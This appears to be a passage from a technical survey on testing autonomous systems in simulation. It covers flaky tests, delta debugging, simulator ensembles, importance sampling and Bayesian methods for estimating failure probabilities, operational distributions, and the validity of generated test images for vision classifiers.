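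A search guided by robustness scores has more reason to rerun inputs that pass, because one unusually high or low score can misdirect it. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a test's settings and first score whether the test was flaky, then reran only the tests they flagged. This took 3,600 to 4,400 simulations instead of 10,000. The lowest scores found this way were better than those from running each test once, but not as good as those from running every test ten times.

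It also helps to know how flaky the simulator is before testing starts. Osikowicz and colleagues suggest running at least 30 random scenarios ten times each, which takes about 25 hours if each run lasts five minutes.

### Delta debugging

Once a tester has a failure that recurs, someone has to find its cause. A test of Orona's lift software covers a full day with thousands of passengers, most of whom have nothing to do with the failure. Delta debugging shrinks such an input by removing parts of it while the failure persists. The classic algorithm splits the input into pieces and tries each piece alone, then the input without each piece. It keeps any smaller version that still fails, and splits the input into finer pieces if none does. It stops when removing any single remaining element would make the failure disappear.

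Each of those decisions relies on one run. If $r$ is 0.2, a shortened input that contains everything needed to cause the failure will still pass four times out of five. The algorithm would then wrongly treat the removed part as necessary.

Valle and colleagues' version for flaky systems replaces the single run with a statistical comparison:

1. Run the original input 30 times, group the failures by their characteristics and choose the largest group as the target.
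2. Remove everything after the failure, then the first half of what remains.
3. Run the shortened input 30 times and check whether it still produces the target failure.
4. If it does, remove more from the beginning. If it doesn't, put some of the removed part back. Halve the size of the change each time, and stop when it is smaller than one element.

The check in step 3 first requires that the odds of the target failure with the original input be at most 1.68 times the odds with the shortened one. If the original fails in 15 of 30 runs, its odds are 1, so the shortened input must fail in at least 12 of 30. A second test compares details of the failures and must find no significant difference. That test can easily miss a real difference when there are few failures to compare.

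Running every attempted cut 30 times is slow. A faster version runs each cut once and keeps it if the resulting failure is similar enough to the original ones. It does the full 30 runs only when a single run doesn't reproduce the failure, or before it returns a result, and goes back to an earlier input if the shortened one doesn't reproduce the failure reliably enough. A third version also tries starting from stable moments, such as when all the lifts are standing still.

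Valle and colleagues tried the method on the lift software, on a small wheeled robot called the Leo Rover that follows model racing circuits, and on robot arms controlled by GR00T N1.7. The faster version saved a significant amount of time in two of six lift scenarios, one of three circuits and three of five arm tasks. Starting from stable moments made one arm task significantly faster and one lift scenario significantly slower. These are the ranges of average results for the third version, with 30 runs per full check:

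| System | Reduction in time to failure | Runs of the shortened input that reproduced the failure | Time to shorten one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts (6 scenarios) | 83–96% | 95–100% | 1.7–3.6 hours |
| Leo Rover (3 circuits) | 60–84% | 93–100% | 3.3–6.8 hours |
| Robot arms (3 long tasks) | 93% | 75–99% | 5–10 minutes |

The arm tasks all show the same reduction because the method reached the smallest number of actions it was allowed to keep. Using ten runs per check usually saved time, and for the lifts it did not significantly change how often the shortened inputs reproduced the failure. On one of the rover's circuits, though, that rate dropped from 100 to 56 per cent. Forty runs per check took the longest in every case and brought no consistent benefit.

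Valle and colleagues also report that the shortened inputs reproduced their failures more often than the originals did. They suggest that random variation has more opportunities to change the system's behavior in a long run. The acceptance rule probably contributes too, since it rejects shortened inputs that fail much less often than the original but not those that fail more often.

A shortened test's higher failure rate is useful for debugging but is a poor measure of risk. Suppose a rover reaches an awkward angle before a bend in 30 per cent of runs, and leaves the track in 90 per cent of those. The original test fails 27 per cent of the time. A shortened test that starts at the awkward angle fails 90 per cent of the time, because every run starts in a position that only 30 per cent of the original runs reach.

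### Agreement between simulators

If a simulator causes the same failure every time, rerunning the test in that simulator can't show that the simulator is at fault. Simulator ensembles address this by running the same test in several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) describes a 70-metre road with three bends where the same lane-keeping software left its lane in the Donkey and BeamNG simulators but stayed within it in Udacity.

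Their tool, MultiSim, runs every candidate road in two simulators during the search. It tries to minimise both the score from each simulator and the difference between the two scores, which leads it to roads on which the car does badly in both. On average, 70 per cent of the failures it found were *simulator-agnostic*, meaning that they also occurred in other simulators. Searching separately in two simulators and merging the results reached 65 per cent, and searching in one simulator reached 47 per cent.

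A failure that occurs in several simulators is unlikely to be caused by a quirk of one of them. Sorokin and colleagues go further and assume that a failure in all three is a true defect in the driving software. But simulators can share a simplification, such as unrealistically clean camera images or tyres that grip too well, so they may all be wrong. When simulators disagree, the failure may still be real, because the simulator in which the car fails may be the more accurate one. Only tests on the real machine can show whether a failure also happens there.

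Flakiness also complicates the comparison between simulators. If a road has a failure probability of 0.2 in each of two simulators, single runs will both fail only 4 per cent of the time and will give different results 32 per cent of the time, even though the risk is the same in both. Requiring both to fail would filter out rare failures, just as the three reruns did. Rerunning the test in each simulator and comparing the estimated probabilities is better.

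### Whether to discard rare failures

Some testers remove flaky tests. Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software*, left out the 1 to 5 per cent of their tests that were flaky. There are practical reasons to do this. *SensoDat* (2024), which describes a dataset of simulated driving tests, points out that a flaky test can block a software release even though the cause may lie in the test code rather than the car. An engineer who sees such a test pass after a change also can't tell whether the change fixed anything.

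Few of the flaky tests that people have inspected were meaningless. Amini and colleagues watched ten runs each of 40 flaky CARLA tests, and only one test showed something physically impossible, when the streets disappeared from under the car. In 11 others, a vehicle became unstable, for example by spinning on the spot. The remaining 28 showed ordinary driving that differed slightly between runs, sometimes enough to affect whether the car crashed.

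A scene that causes a crash in 5 per cent of runs is still a hazard. If the scene is common, it can add more to the operational failure probability than a rare scene that always causes a crash. A rule that keeps only repeatable failures would discard the hospital robot's doorway collisions, described in the first section, and keep its crashes in the dark corridor. Testers can remove flaky tests from the automatic release checks, where they do the most harm, and still record how often each one failed.

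Rare failures are harder to fix. If a failure occurs in 90 per cent of runs, two passes in a row after a repair are good evidence that the repair helped, because the old version would do that only 1 per cent of the time. If a failure occurs in 5 per cent of runs, equally strong evidence takes 90 passes in a row.

Recording a failure when it happens can let engineers reproduce it without rerunning the simulation. Huai and colleagues' tool, DeFT, saves the messages that Apollo's modules exchange during a simulation, works out which of them the planning module used at each step, and feeds them to the planner again. Since the planner is deterministic, it makes the same bad decision every time. DeFT reproduced 658 collision failures and cut the time to reproduce them by 44 to 78 per cent. However, the recorded messages don't change in response to a new decision. A replay can show that a repaired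 planner chooses a different path, but the engineer still needs new simulations to find out whether that path avoids the crash.

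## Estimating how often the system will fail in use

A hospital that wants to know how many collisions to expect from its delivery robots needs the operational failure probability, $P_{\text{fail}}$. The simplest way to estimate it is plain Monte Carlo sampling, in which the tester draws inputs from the operational distribution $p$, runs each one once and divides the number of failures by the number of tests. Flaky inputs need no reruns, because a scene that fails in 20 per cent of its runs will fail in about 20 per cent of the tests that use it.

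### How many plain tests it takes

With $n$ tests and rare failures, the estimate of $P_{\text{fail}}$ has a standard error of about $\sqrt{P_{\text{fail}}/n}$. Reducing this error to 10 per cent of $P_{\text{fail}}$ takes about $100/P_{\text{fail}}$ tests. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule, stating that a failure probability of $10^{-r}$ needs $10^{r+2}$ runs. The robot's doorway collisions happen once in 100,000 deliveries, so estimating their probability this precisely takes about ten million simulated deliveries.

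If no test fails, the tester can still calculate an upper limit. A system with failure probability $P$ passes all $n$ tests with probability $(1-P)^n$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives

$$(1-P)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad P \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The commercial truck described earlier had no collisions in 2,000 random runs, so its collision probability in such runs is below about 0.15 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The limit applies only to the noise model that the testers assumed.

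Demanding a clean record is hard on good systems. Suppose the highest acceptable failure probability is one in 1,000. Passing 3,000 tests in a row would show that a system meets it, but a system that fails only once in 2,000 runs has just a 22 per cent chance of doing so. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a formula for a test that allows some failures:

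$$n \ge \left(\frac{z_\alpha\,\sigma + z_\beta\,\sigma_0}{P_0 - P}\right)^2$$

$P_0$ is the highest acceptable failure probability and $P$ is the one the developer expects. The standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result is $\sigma = \sqrt{P(1-P)}$ at the expected probability, and $\sigma_0$ is calculated the same way from $P_0$. The tester accepts a risk $\alpha$ of rejecting a system that is as good as expected and a risk $\beta$ of passing one that is only at the limit. The $z$ values come from the normal distribution, and both are 1.645 if both risks are 5 per cent. With those risks, distinguishing an expected failure rate of one in 2,000 from a limit of one in 1,000 takes about 31,500 tests, or 109 days on one machine at five minutes per simulation.

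### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces this cost by drawing tests from another distribution $q$, under which failures are more common, and correcting for the change. Let $y(x)$ be 1 if input $x$ fails and 0 if it passes. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ leaves the failure probability unchanged:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \int y(x)\,p(x)\,dx = \int y(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx$$

The right-hand side is an average over draws from $q$, so the tester can estimate it from $n$ such draws:

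$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,y(x_i), \qquad w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Suppose the failing inputs have a total operational probability of 0.001, and $q$ assigns half of all tests to them, in proportion to their operational probabilities. Each failure then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Out of 1,000 tests, about 500 fail and their weights add up to about 1. Dividing by 1,000 gives the true value, 0.001. The standard error is about 0.00003, or 3 per cent of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about a million tests to reach the same standard error.

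The best possible $q$ draws only failures, in proportion to how likely they are in use. Every weight then equals $P_{\text{fail}}$, so a single test gives $P_{\text{fail}}$ exactly, as Renganathan and Booth (2026) prove in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*. Constructing this distribution requires already knowing which inputs fail, but it is a useful target, and diffusion-based failure sampling also tries to learn it.

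Many methods approach this target in two stages. They first train a surrogate on some of the real tests and use it to design $q$, then run new tests for the estimate. Renganathan and Booth object that this wastes the training tests. In their method, every real test both improves the surrogate and counts towards the estimate, and the surrogate's predictions shape the next version of $q$.

### Failures that the proposal misses

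The estimate is correct on average only if $q$ gives some probability to every failure that can occur in use. Suppose the system in the example also fails in another part of the input space, with an operational probability of 0.002, and tests drawn from $q$ never fall there. The true failure probability rises from 0.001 to 0.003, but the 1,000 tests still give about 500 failures of weight 0.002, and so an estimate of 0.001 with a standard error of 0.00003. The 95 per cent confidence interval, from about 0.00094 to 0.00106, does not contain the true value.

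Giving the missed region a tiny probability satisfies the mathematical condition but doesn't help much. If $q$ sends one test in a million there, each such test has a weight of 2,000. With 1,000 tests per batch, about 999 batches in 1,000 contain no such test and again give an estimate of 0.001. The remaining batch gives an estimate of about 2, which is impossible for a probability. The average over all the batches is 0.003, as the theory predicts, but a tester has only one batch from which to estimate the probability.

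An estimate can be far too low while its sample variance looks fine, because both are calculated from the same tests. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) describes this problem. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves that a small sample variance is necessary but not sufficient for an accurate result.

A common defence is to draw some of the tests from $p$ itself. Renganathan and Booth do this, and show that their method covers the whole input space if the number of tests is unlimited. With limited tests the protection is weaker. If 100 of the 1,000 tests come from $p$, the chance that at least one lands in the missed region is 18 per cent. It takes about 1,500 such draws to raise the chance to 95 per cent. By the $3/n$ rule, if 100 draws from $p$ reveal no new kind of failure, an undiscovered region could still have a probability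 of up to 3 per cent, thirty times the estimate in the example.

### Bayesian safety validation

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses a surrogate both to choose the tests and to calculate the final estimate. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which treats the unknown function as random and assumes nearby inputs have similar results. After each batch of tests, it gives every untested input a prediction and a standard deviation $\hat\sigma(x)$, which grows with distance from past tests. The oracle returns only pass or fail, so the method fits the process to transformed versions of these results and converts its output into a predicted failure probability $\hat f(x)$.

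In each round $t$, three rules choose one test each:

1. *Exploration* picks the input with the highest value of $\hat\sigma(x)\,p(x)^{1/\alpha t}$, which favours likely inputs that the surrogate is unsure about.
2. *Boundary refinement* picks the highest value of $\big[\hat f(x)(1-\hat f(x)) + 0.1\,\hat\sigma(x)\big]\,p(x)^{1/\alpha t}$. The product $\hat f(1-\hat f)$ peaks where the predicted failure probability is one half, so these tests gather along the line between passes and failures.
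3. *Failure sampling* draws an input at random from $p$, restricted to the area where $\hat f(x) + 0.1\,\hat\sigma(x)$ is at least 0.5. This imitates the ideal $q$.

The exponent $1/\alpha t$ gradually removes the preference for likely inputs. With $\alpha = 1$, an input that is 100 times less likely than another gets 1 per cent of the other's weight in round 1, 63 per cent in round 10 and 95 per cent in round 100.

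The final calculation depends on whether the system is deterministic. If it is, the method lays a grid of 500 by 500 points over the two inputs, and the surrogate labels each point as a pass ($\hat g = 0$) or a failure ($\hat g = 1$). The estimate is the share of operational probability on the failing points:

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}} = \frac{\sum_i p(x_i)\,\hat g(x_i)}{\sum_i p(x_i)}$$

The real tests affect this sum only through the surrogate. If the surrogate has missed a pocket of failures, the sum counts that pocket as safe, however fine the grid is. For systems with random outcomes, the method instead multiplies each real verdict by its importance weight, adds up the results, and divides by the sum of the weights. It can then also draw the tests for exploration and boundary refinement at random, so that each test has a known $q$.

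Moss and colleagues tried the method on three artificial problems with known answers. After 999 tests, its estimates were off by 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1 per cent. They also trained the same surrogate on evenly spaced or random tests. The smallest errors from these alternatives were 26, 17 and 0.3 per cent, so choosing the tests well made a large difference on two of the three problems.

### The runway detector

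The main experiment tested a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's front camera. A flight simulator produced each image from two numbers, the approach angle (1 to 7 degrees) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles). An image counted as a failure if the network missed the runway. For the operational distribution, Moss and colleagues assumed that angles follow a bell curve centered on 3 degrees with a standard deviation of half a degree, and that shorter distances are more likely.

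The system failed in 571 (57 per cent) of the method's 999 tests. The estimated probability of failure in use was 0.0058, so 999 tests drawn at random from normal use would have produced only about six failures. The estimate settled after a little over 400 tests.

Nobody knows the detector's true failure probability, so the experiment doesn't show how accurate 0.0058 is. A stable estimate could still be wrong if the surrogate had missed a group of failures. About 17,000 plain simulations would check the figure to within roughly 10 per cent. The estimate is per image rather than per landing, and it leaves out weather, time of day and other airports.

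Moss and colleagues stress that the result also depends heavily on the assumed distribution, and they recommend fitting it to flight data. Under their bell curve, 0.13 per cent of approaches are steeper than 4.5 degrees. If the standard deviation were three-quarters of a degree, 2.3 per cent would be that steep, and any failures at those angles would count 17 times as much in the estimate. The team was using the method to supplement the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

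To find out what each rule contributes, Moss and colleagues removed them in turn on an artificial problem with two separate square failure regions, one less likely than the other. Each version had 90 tests, repeated with five random seeds:

| Rules used | Hit rate | Error in the estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4% | 4.4% |
| Boundary refinement | 41% | 93.7% |
| Failure sampling | 71% | 21.7% |
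| Exploration and boundary refinement | 19% | 18.5% |
| Boundary refinement and failure sampling | 44% | 24.8% |
| Exploration and failure sampling | 32% | 10.1% |
| All three | 30% | 3.6% |

Exploration alone found the fewest failures and gave the second-best estimate. Failure sampling alone found the most, but its error was about five times as large. The experiment used five seeds on one artificial problem, so the gap between 3.6 and 4.4 per cent is too small to show that using all three rules together is better than exploration alone. It does show that a method with a high hit rate can still give an inaccurate estimate.

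A benchmark with random outcomes used a simulated agent that moves up or down a line, can measure its position well only near a light, and has to stop close to a target. In rare cases the agent never stops. This happened in 0.041 per cent of 100,000 tests chosen by plain sampling and in about 9 per cent of the tests chosen by Bayesian safety validation. The method's estimate of how often this failure occurs was also steadier than plain sampling's with the same number of tests. A more common failure, stopping in the wrong place, occurred in 41 per cent of the method's tests and 15 per cent of the plain ones, but the two estimates of its frequency were about equally good.

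### Guarantees for each region

A single Gaussian process can struggle if the robustness score changes smoothly in one part of the input space and jumps in another. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *PART-X*, divide the space into boxes and fit a separate process to each. The algorithm, Part-X, starts with one box that covers all inputs and works as follows:

1. Run tests in the box, some spread out and some where the surrogate predicts the lowest scores.
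2. Use the surrogate to calculate upper and lower limits for the scores in the box.
3. Label the box as safe if both limits are above zero and as failing if both are below. Otherwise cut it in two and return to step 1 for each half.

The algorithm continues to run some tests in labelled boxes and withdraws a label if new results contradict it. It outputs a map of safe, failing and undecided boxes, with an estimate of the volume of inputs that fail.

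The theorems put a limit on the volume of wrongly labelled inputs and a minimum on the probability that the limit holds. Each labelled box multiplies that minimum by $1-\delta$, where

$$\delta = \frac{\ln(1/\pi) + \ln(1/\alpha) + 2\ln n + 1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of tests in the box, $\alpha$ is a significance level and $\pi$ is a probability taken from the surrogate. With 100 tests, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\pi = 0.5$, $\delta$ is about 0.14. With twenty such boxes, the guaranteed probability falls to about 5 per cent, which makes the guarantee nearly worthless. With 1,000 tests in each box, the guaranteed probability would be about 69 per cent.

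The proofs also assume that the system is deterministic, that its score is bounded and smooth within each of a set of regions, and that the surrogate's parameters are known. In practice, the algorithm estimates these parameters from the same tests.

Pedrielli and colleagues tried Part-X on a simulated F-16 with an autopilot that should stop it from hitting the ground. The inputs were the aircraft's three starting angles, and the starting altitude set how difficult the task was. They repeated each search 50 times with 5,000 simulations:

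| Starting altitude | Part-X searches that found a failure | Random searches that found a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2,300 feet | 50 | 50 |
| 2,338 feet | 35 | 15 |
| 2,338.2 feet | 23 | 6 |
| 2,338.4 feet | 4 | 0 |
| 2,350 feet | 0 | 0 |

At 2,300 feet, where failures were common enough to check, the estimates of the failing volume from Part-X and random sampling differed by about 1 per cent. At 2,350 feet, Part-X still estimated a tiny failing volume, but its confidence interval included zero. Pedrielli and colleagues call this result inconclusive and leave the engineer to decide whether to run more tests.

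Volume counts every combination of angles equally, so it equals the operational failure probability only if all combinations are equally likely in use. A tester could add up the operational probability of the failing boxes instead, but the guarantee would not apply to that total, because a wrongly labelled box can be small and still contain the most common inputs.

### Long runs

Maps and grids become impractical when an input has hundreds of numbers. Subset simulation avoids them by splitting a rare failure into stages that are each fairly common. For example, one run in ten might come within 20 metres of a pedestrian, one in ten of those within 10 metres, and so on. Six such stages give a probability of one in a million. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving-system testing, practitioners reported already using similar techniques and named scenarios with many parameters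 as a key limitation.

Importance sampling works poorly on long runs, because the weight of a run is the product of the ratios $p/q$ at all its steps. If the ratio is 0.9 at each of 200 steps, the run's weight is less than one in a billion. Small differences between $p$ and $q$ at each step can therefore make the weights very unequal, so that a few runs dominate the estimate.

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, let the choice of each disturbance depend on the current situation. A small neural network takes the state $s_t$, such as the positions and speeds of a car and a pedestrian, and returns a bell curve from which to draw the next disturbance $x_t$. With $d(x_t \mid s_t)$ as the disturbance's probability density in real use, the weight of a run is

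$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{d(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)}$$

Everything else about the run has the same probability under both distributions and cancels out.

The algorithm keeps a set of runs and generates a new candidate for each one. The candidate replaces the old run with probability $\min(1, w'/w)$, where $w'$ and $w$ are the weights of the new and old runs, each multiplied by a smooth score that is near 1 for failures and falls towards 0 for safe runs. The network then trains on the updated set. The smooth score lets it learn from runs that come close to failing at the start, when there are hardly any failures. The final estimate uses all the runs, weighted without the smooth score.

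The experiments covered four simulated systems with failure probabilities between 2 and 7 in 100,000. Each method had 50,000 runs per trial, and the table gives its average error over ten trials, as a percentage of a reference value from ten million plain runs:

| System | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy method | Reinforcement learning | State-dependent proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
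| Car at a crossing | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The reference values themselves have standard errors of 4 to 7 per cent, so the smallest errors in the table are close to the smallest the experiment could measure.

The cross-entropy method missed a failure region in the pendulum problem. The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, but the method learned to push it in only one direction. Its estimates were about 54 per cent too low on average, and they varied so little between trials that repeating the whole procedure would not have revealed the error. The state-dependent version pushed the pendulum further in whichever direction it was already leaning, so it found both kinds of fall.

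This approach needs more access than Bayesian safety validation. The tester has to read the simulator's state at every step, control the disturbances as the run proceeds, know their real distribution and have a numeric score. The estimate is unbiased only if the proposal can produce every failure that can occur in use. A bell-curve proposal meets that condition in theory, but 50,000 runs can still miss an unlikely kind of failure.

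### Where the operational distribution comes from

All these estimates take $p$ as given. Wiesbrock argues that without a realistic $p$, failures found in testing mean little for an AI system. A network that learns from examples will always get some inputs wrong, and engineers can't fix a single wrong answer as they would fix a line of code. If a classifier mistakes a panda for a gibbon, that one error doesn't show whether the classifier fails on one image in ten or one in 10,000.

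One of his examples is a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 per cent, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 per cent. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there would be 90.7 per cent. Both testers could have calculated this by weighting their separate results for cats and dogs by each animal's share in Germany.

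Wiesbrock builds the distribution from a structured description of the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. For an automated train, the description covers tracks, signals, weather, and people and vehicles near the line. Each property has a few classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong for wind. Experts or statistics supply the frequency of each class and simple rules for how properties depend on one another, for example that high-speed lines have no tight curves. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of combinations of classes, and the tester draws test cases from them.

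The tester can also reweight old results by multiplying the failure rate in each class by the frequency of that class and adding the products. This can correct a misleading hit rate, but only for classes that contain tests. In the hospital example, reweighting would reduce the 60 per cent hit rate to about one in ten million, the frequency of the dark corridor. If the search had run no tests in doorways, the result would be at least 100 times too low, because it would leave out the collisions there. Wiesbrock therefore requires tests in every class with a non-negligible probability.

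Reweighting also assumes that the tests in a class are typical of it, but a failure search is designed to pick atypical ones. Suppose a search tries 500 dog pictures. The classifier is wrong on 60 per cent of the 400 that show black dogs at night and on 12 per cent of the rest, so the measured error rate for dogs is about 50 per cent. If only one dog picture in 20 shows a black dog at night in use, the true rate is about 14 per cent, and weighting by species doesn't correct the overestimate. Wiesbrock suggests splitting classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one, but concedes that this is hardly possible to do systematically with realistic resources. Importance sampling avoids the problem by weighting each input separately, but it requires $q$, which an evolutionary search doesn't provide.

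The frequencies are uncertain as well. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) estimates them from small usage logs without committing to one prior assumption about usage. If $m$ of $M$ logged cases belong to a class, its frequency lies between $m/(M+s)$ and $(m+s)/(M+s)$, where $s$ sets how cautious the estimate is. Suppose a hospital has logged 200 robot deliveries, and the robot met someone in a doorway in two of them. With $s = 2$, the frequency of doorway scenes is between 1 and 2 per cent. A scene that never appears in the log, such as the dark corridor, could have any frequency up to 1 per cent. At 1 per cent, it would cause about a thousand times as many collisions as the doorway scenes. Usage records can also lack detail, and *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) shows that attempts to use such coarse data conservatively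 can lead to optimistic claims.

Wiesbrock's objection is strongest against treating a few failures as a measure of reliability, and weaker where a requirement applies to each group of inputs separately. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a train may fail to detect a person on the track in at most one case in 100 million. It misses light-skinned people once in ten billion cases and dark-skinned people once in 50 million. If both groups are equally common, the average just about meets the limit, although the rate for dark-skinned people is twice what is allowed. A tester has to measure each group's failure rate separately. To show by plain sampling that a group meets the limit would take 300 million tests without a single failure.

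## Vision systems: making images that are hard but still valid

A 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image is a list of 784 numbers. Almost every such list looks like static, but an image classifier will still give it a label. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, contrast this with ordinary software, which can check its inputs, as when a square-root function rejects a negative number. A classifier of animals will name an animal even if the picture shows a car. A search that changes pixels freely can therefore find any number of wrong answers from which the tester learns nothing about the system in use.

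Riccio and Tonella call an image valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the classifier's labels. The image doesn't have to look realistic or be one that could occur in use. A valid image can still make a bad test. Suppose a search starts from a handwritten 5 and alters it until it looks like a 6. A classifier that labels it 6 is right, but the test counts as a failure because the expected label is still 5.

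### Four ways to encode an image

| What the search changes | How the tester knows the correct answer | How the image can become invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | The original image's label carries over | Small changes add up until nobody can recognise the picture |
| Settings of a transformation, such as the density of fog or the angle of a rotation | The original label carries over | The fog hides the object, or the rotation turns a 6 into a 9 |
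| Scene parameters in a simulator, such as positions and lighting | The simulator has a record of everything in the scene | The scene is impossible, or it looks unlike a camera image |
| The internal code of a generative model | The label comes from the starting image, or from the class or prompt given to the model | The picture drifts into another class or becomes a jumble of parts |

Images made by changing pixels stay close to the original, so they leave most of the input space untested. Riccio and Tonella consider such changes more relevant to security than to ordinary use, because they rarely occur without an attacker or a faulty camera.

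Transformations can imitate real conditions and have only a few parameters to search, but they can remove what the label describes. Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024), in *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, tried a tool that changes the weather in street photographs, and measured how accurately a neural network outlined the cars. The median accuracy was 80 to 90 per cent for sunshine, night and snow at night, but only 10 per cent for rain and for snow by day. The tool had erased the cars from the rainy and snowy daytime pictures, so the low scores are not evidence that the network performs poorly in bad weather.

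When test images are generated from scene parameters, the correct answer is usually certain, and the main worry is whether the images are realistic. The runway detector tests described earlier encoded images this way, with only two parameters to search.

A generative model turns a list of numbers, called a *latent code*, into a picture. A small change to the code can alter the pose, style or colours of the whole picture, so a search can reach images quite unlike the existing ones. The label is least certain with this method, because a small change to the code may also change what the picture shows.

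### What people made of the images

Riccio and Tonella tested five tools of the time. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels and use the network's internal activity, so they are white-box tools. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations search inside generative models. DeepJanus redraws a digit as a set of curves and moves their control points, which is similar to using scene parameters.

The tools had to make classifiers fail on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and everyday objects (ImageNet). The expected answer was always 5 for the digits and "pizza" for the objects. Each tool made 100 images for each digit dataset and 20 for ImageNet. The study had 220 assessors, two for each image, and left out images on which the two disagreed. In each cell, the first figure is the share of images that were valid, and the second is the share of valid images that still showed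 a 5 or a pizza:

| Tool | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100%, 99% | 96%, 50% | 100%, 95% |
| Sinvad | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99%, 54% | 81%, 46% | 100%, 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | not tested |

All of these images had made a classifier give an unexpected answer, so by that measure every tool would have a hit rate of 100 per cent. For Sinvad on house numbers, only about 8 in 100 of those failures were real, because most of its pictures were convincing house numbers but no longer showed a 5. DeepJanus had a different problem on house numbers, because its curves turned colour photographs into black-and-white outlines. The ImageNet figures are rough. Sinvad's come from only ten images, because the assessors disagreed about the other ten.

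Human judgement is slow, so Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators. Each trains a neural network to compress and rebuild the classifier's training images, then rejects any new image that the network rebuilds badly. Neither checks whether the label has changed. The validators agreed with people about 78 per cent of the time. On ImageNet they accepted everything, including four Sinvad images that people had rejected. On DeepXplore's handwritten digits, one validator rejected 65 of the 75 images that people accepted, and accepted all 18 that people rejected. DeepXplore had made some digits almost completely black or white, and a nearly blank picture is probably easy to rebuild.

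### Newer generative models

Generative models have improved greatly since those tools appeared. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) ran the same evolutionary search with three kinds of model. The first, a variational autoencoder (VAE), learns to compress images into codes and rebuild them. The second, a generative adversarial network (GAN), trains an image generator against another network that tries to tell its images from real ones. The third, Stable Diffusion, is a diffusion model that generates images from a written prompt.

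The search changed the latent code to lower this score:

$$\text{score} = \text{confidence in the expected label} - \text{highest confidence in any other label}$$

This works like a robustness score, with failures below zero, but it requires a classifier that reports its confidence in each label.

Each model made 100 starting images, and the search used those that the classifier labelled correctly. The study used 364 human assessors, again two per image. The table gives the results for the larger of two step sizes. The first number in each cell is how many images the classifier got wrong, and the second is how many of those were usable, meaning that both assessors found them valid and the label had not changed:

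| Images | VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99, 36 | 96, 42 | 87, 12 |
| House numbers | 66, 8 | 83, 15 | 95, 4 |
| Small photos of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 39, 4 | 69, 5 | 87, 37 |
| Teddy bears (ImageNet) | 14, 9 | 85, 23 | 87, 46 |
| Pizzas (ImageNet) | 25, 15 | 99, 44 | 73, 63 |

Diffusion would be the best choice for house numbers if we counted only wrong answers, but it produced the fewest usable tests. It was clearly the best on photographs. The VAE failed at an earlier stage on ImageNet, since the classifier recognised only 14 of its 100 starting images of teddy bears. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* reports a similar problem with Sinvad, whose VAE couldn't handle 300-by-300-pixel ImageNet images.

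Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps make images less valid overall, but there were exceptions. With small steps, diffusion produced 66 misclassified images of house numbers, 15 of which were usable. With larger steps, it produced 95, but only four were usable.

Diffusion is also slow. It took about two seconds to make an ImageNet picture, compared with a fiftieth of a second for the GAN. A search that used its full budget of 250 generations of 25 images would take more than three hours per starting image, although most searches finished much sooner.

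### Keeping codes near the average

One way to get more recognisable pictures is to pull the latent code towards the average code. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied this technique, called truncation, in GANs. If $w$ is a code and $\bar w$ the average, the new code is

$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w)$$

With $\psi = 1$ the code stays as it is, and with $\psi = 0.6$ it keeps 60 per cent of its distance from the average. Lower values make the pictures more typical but less varied.

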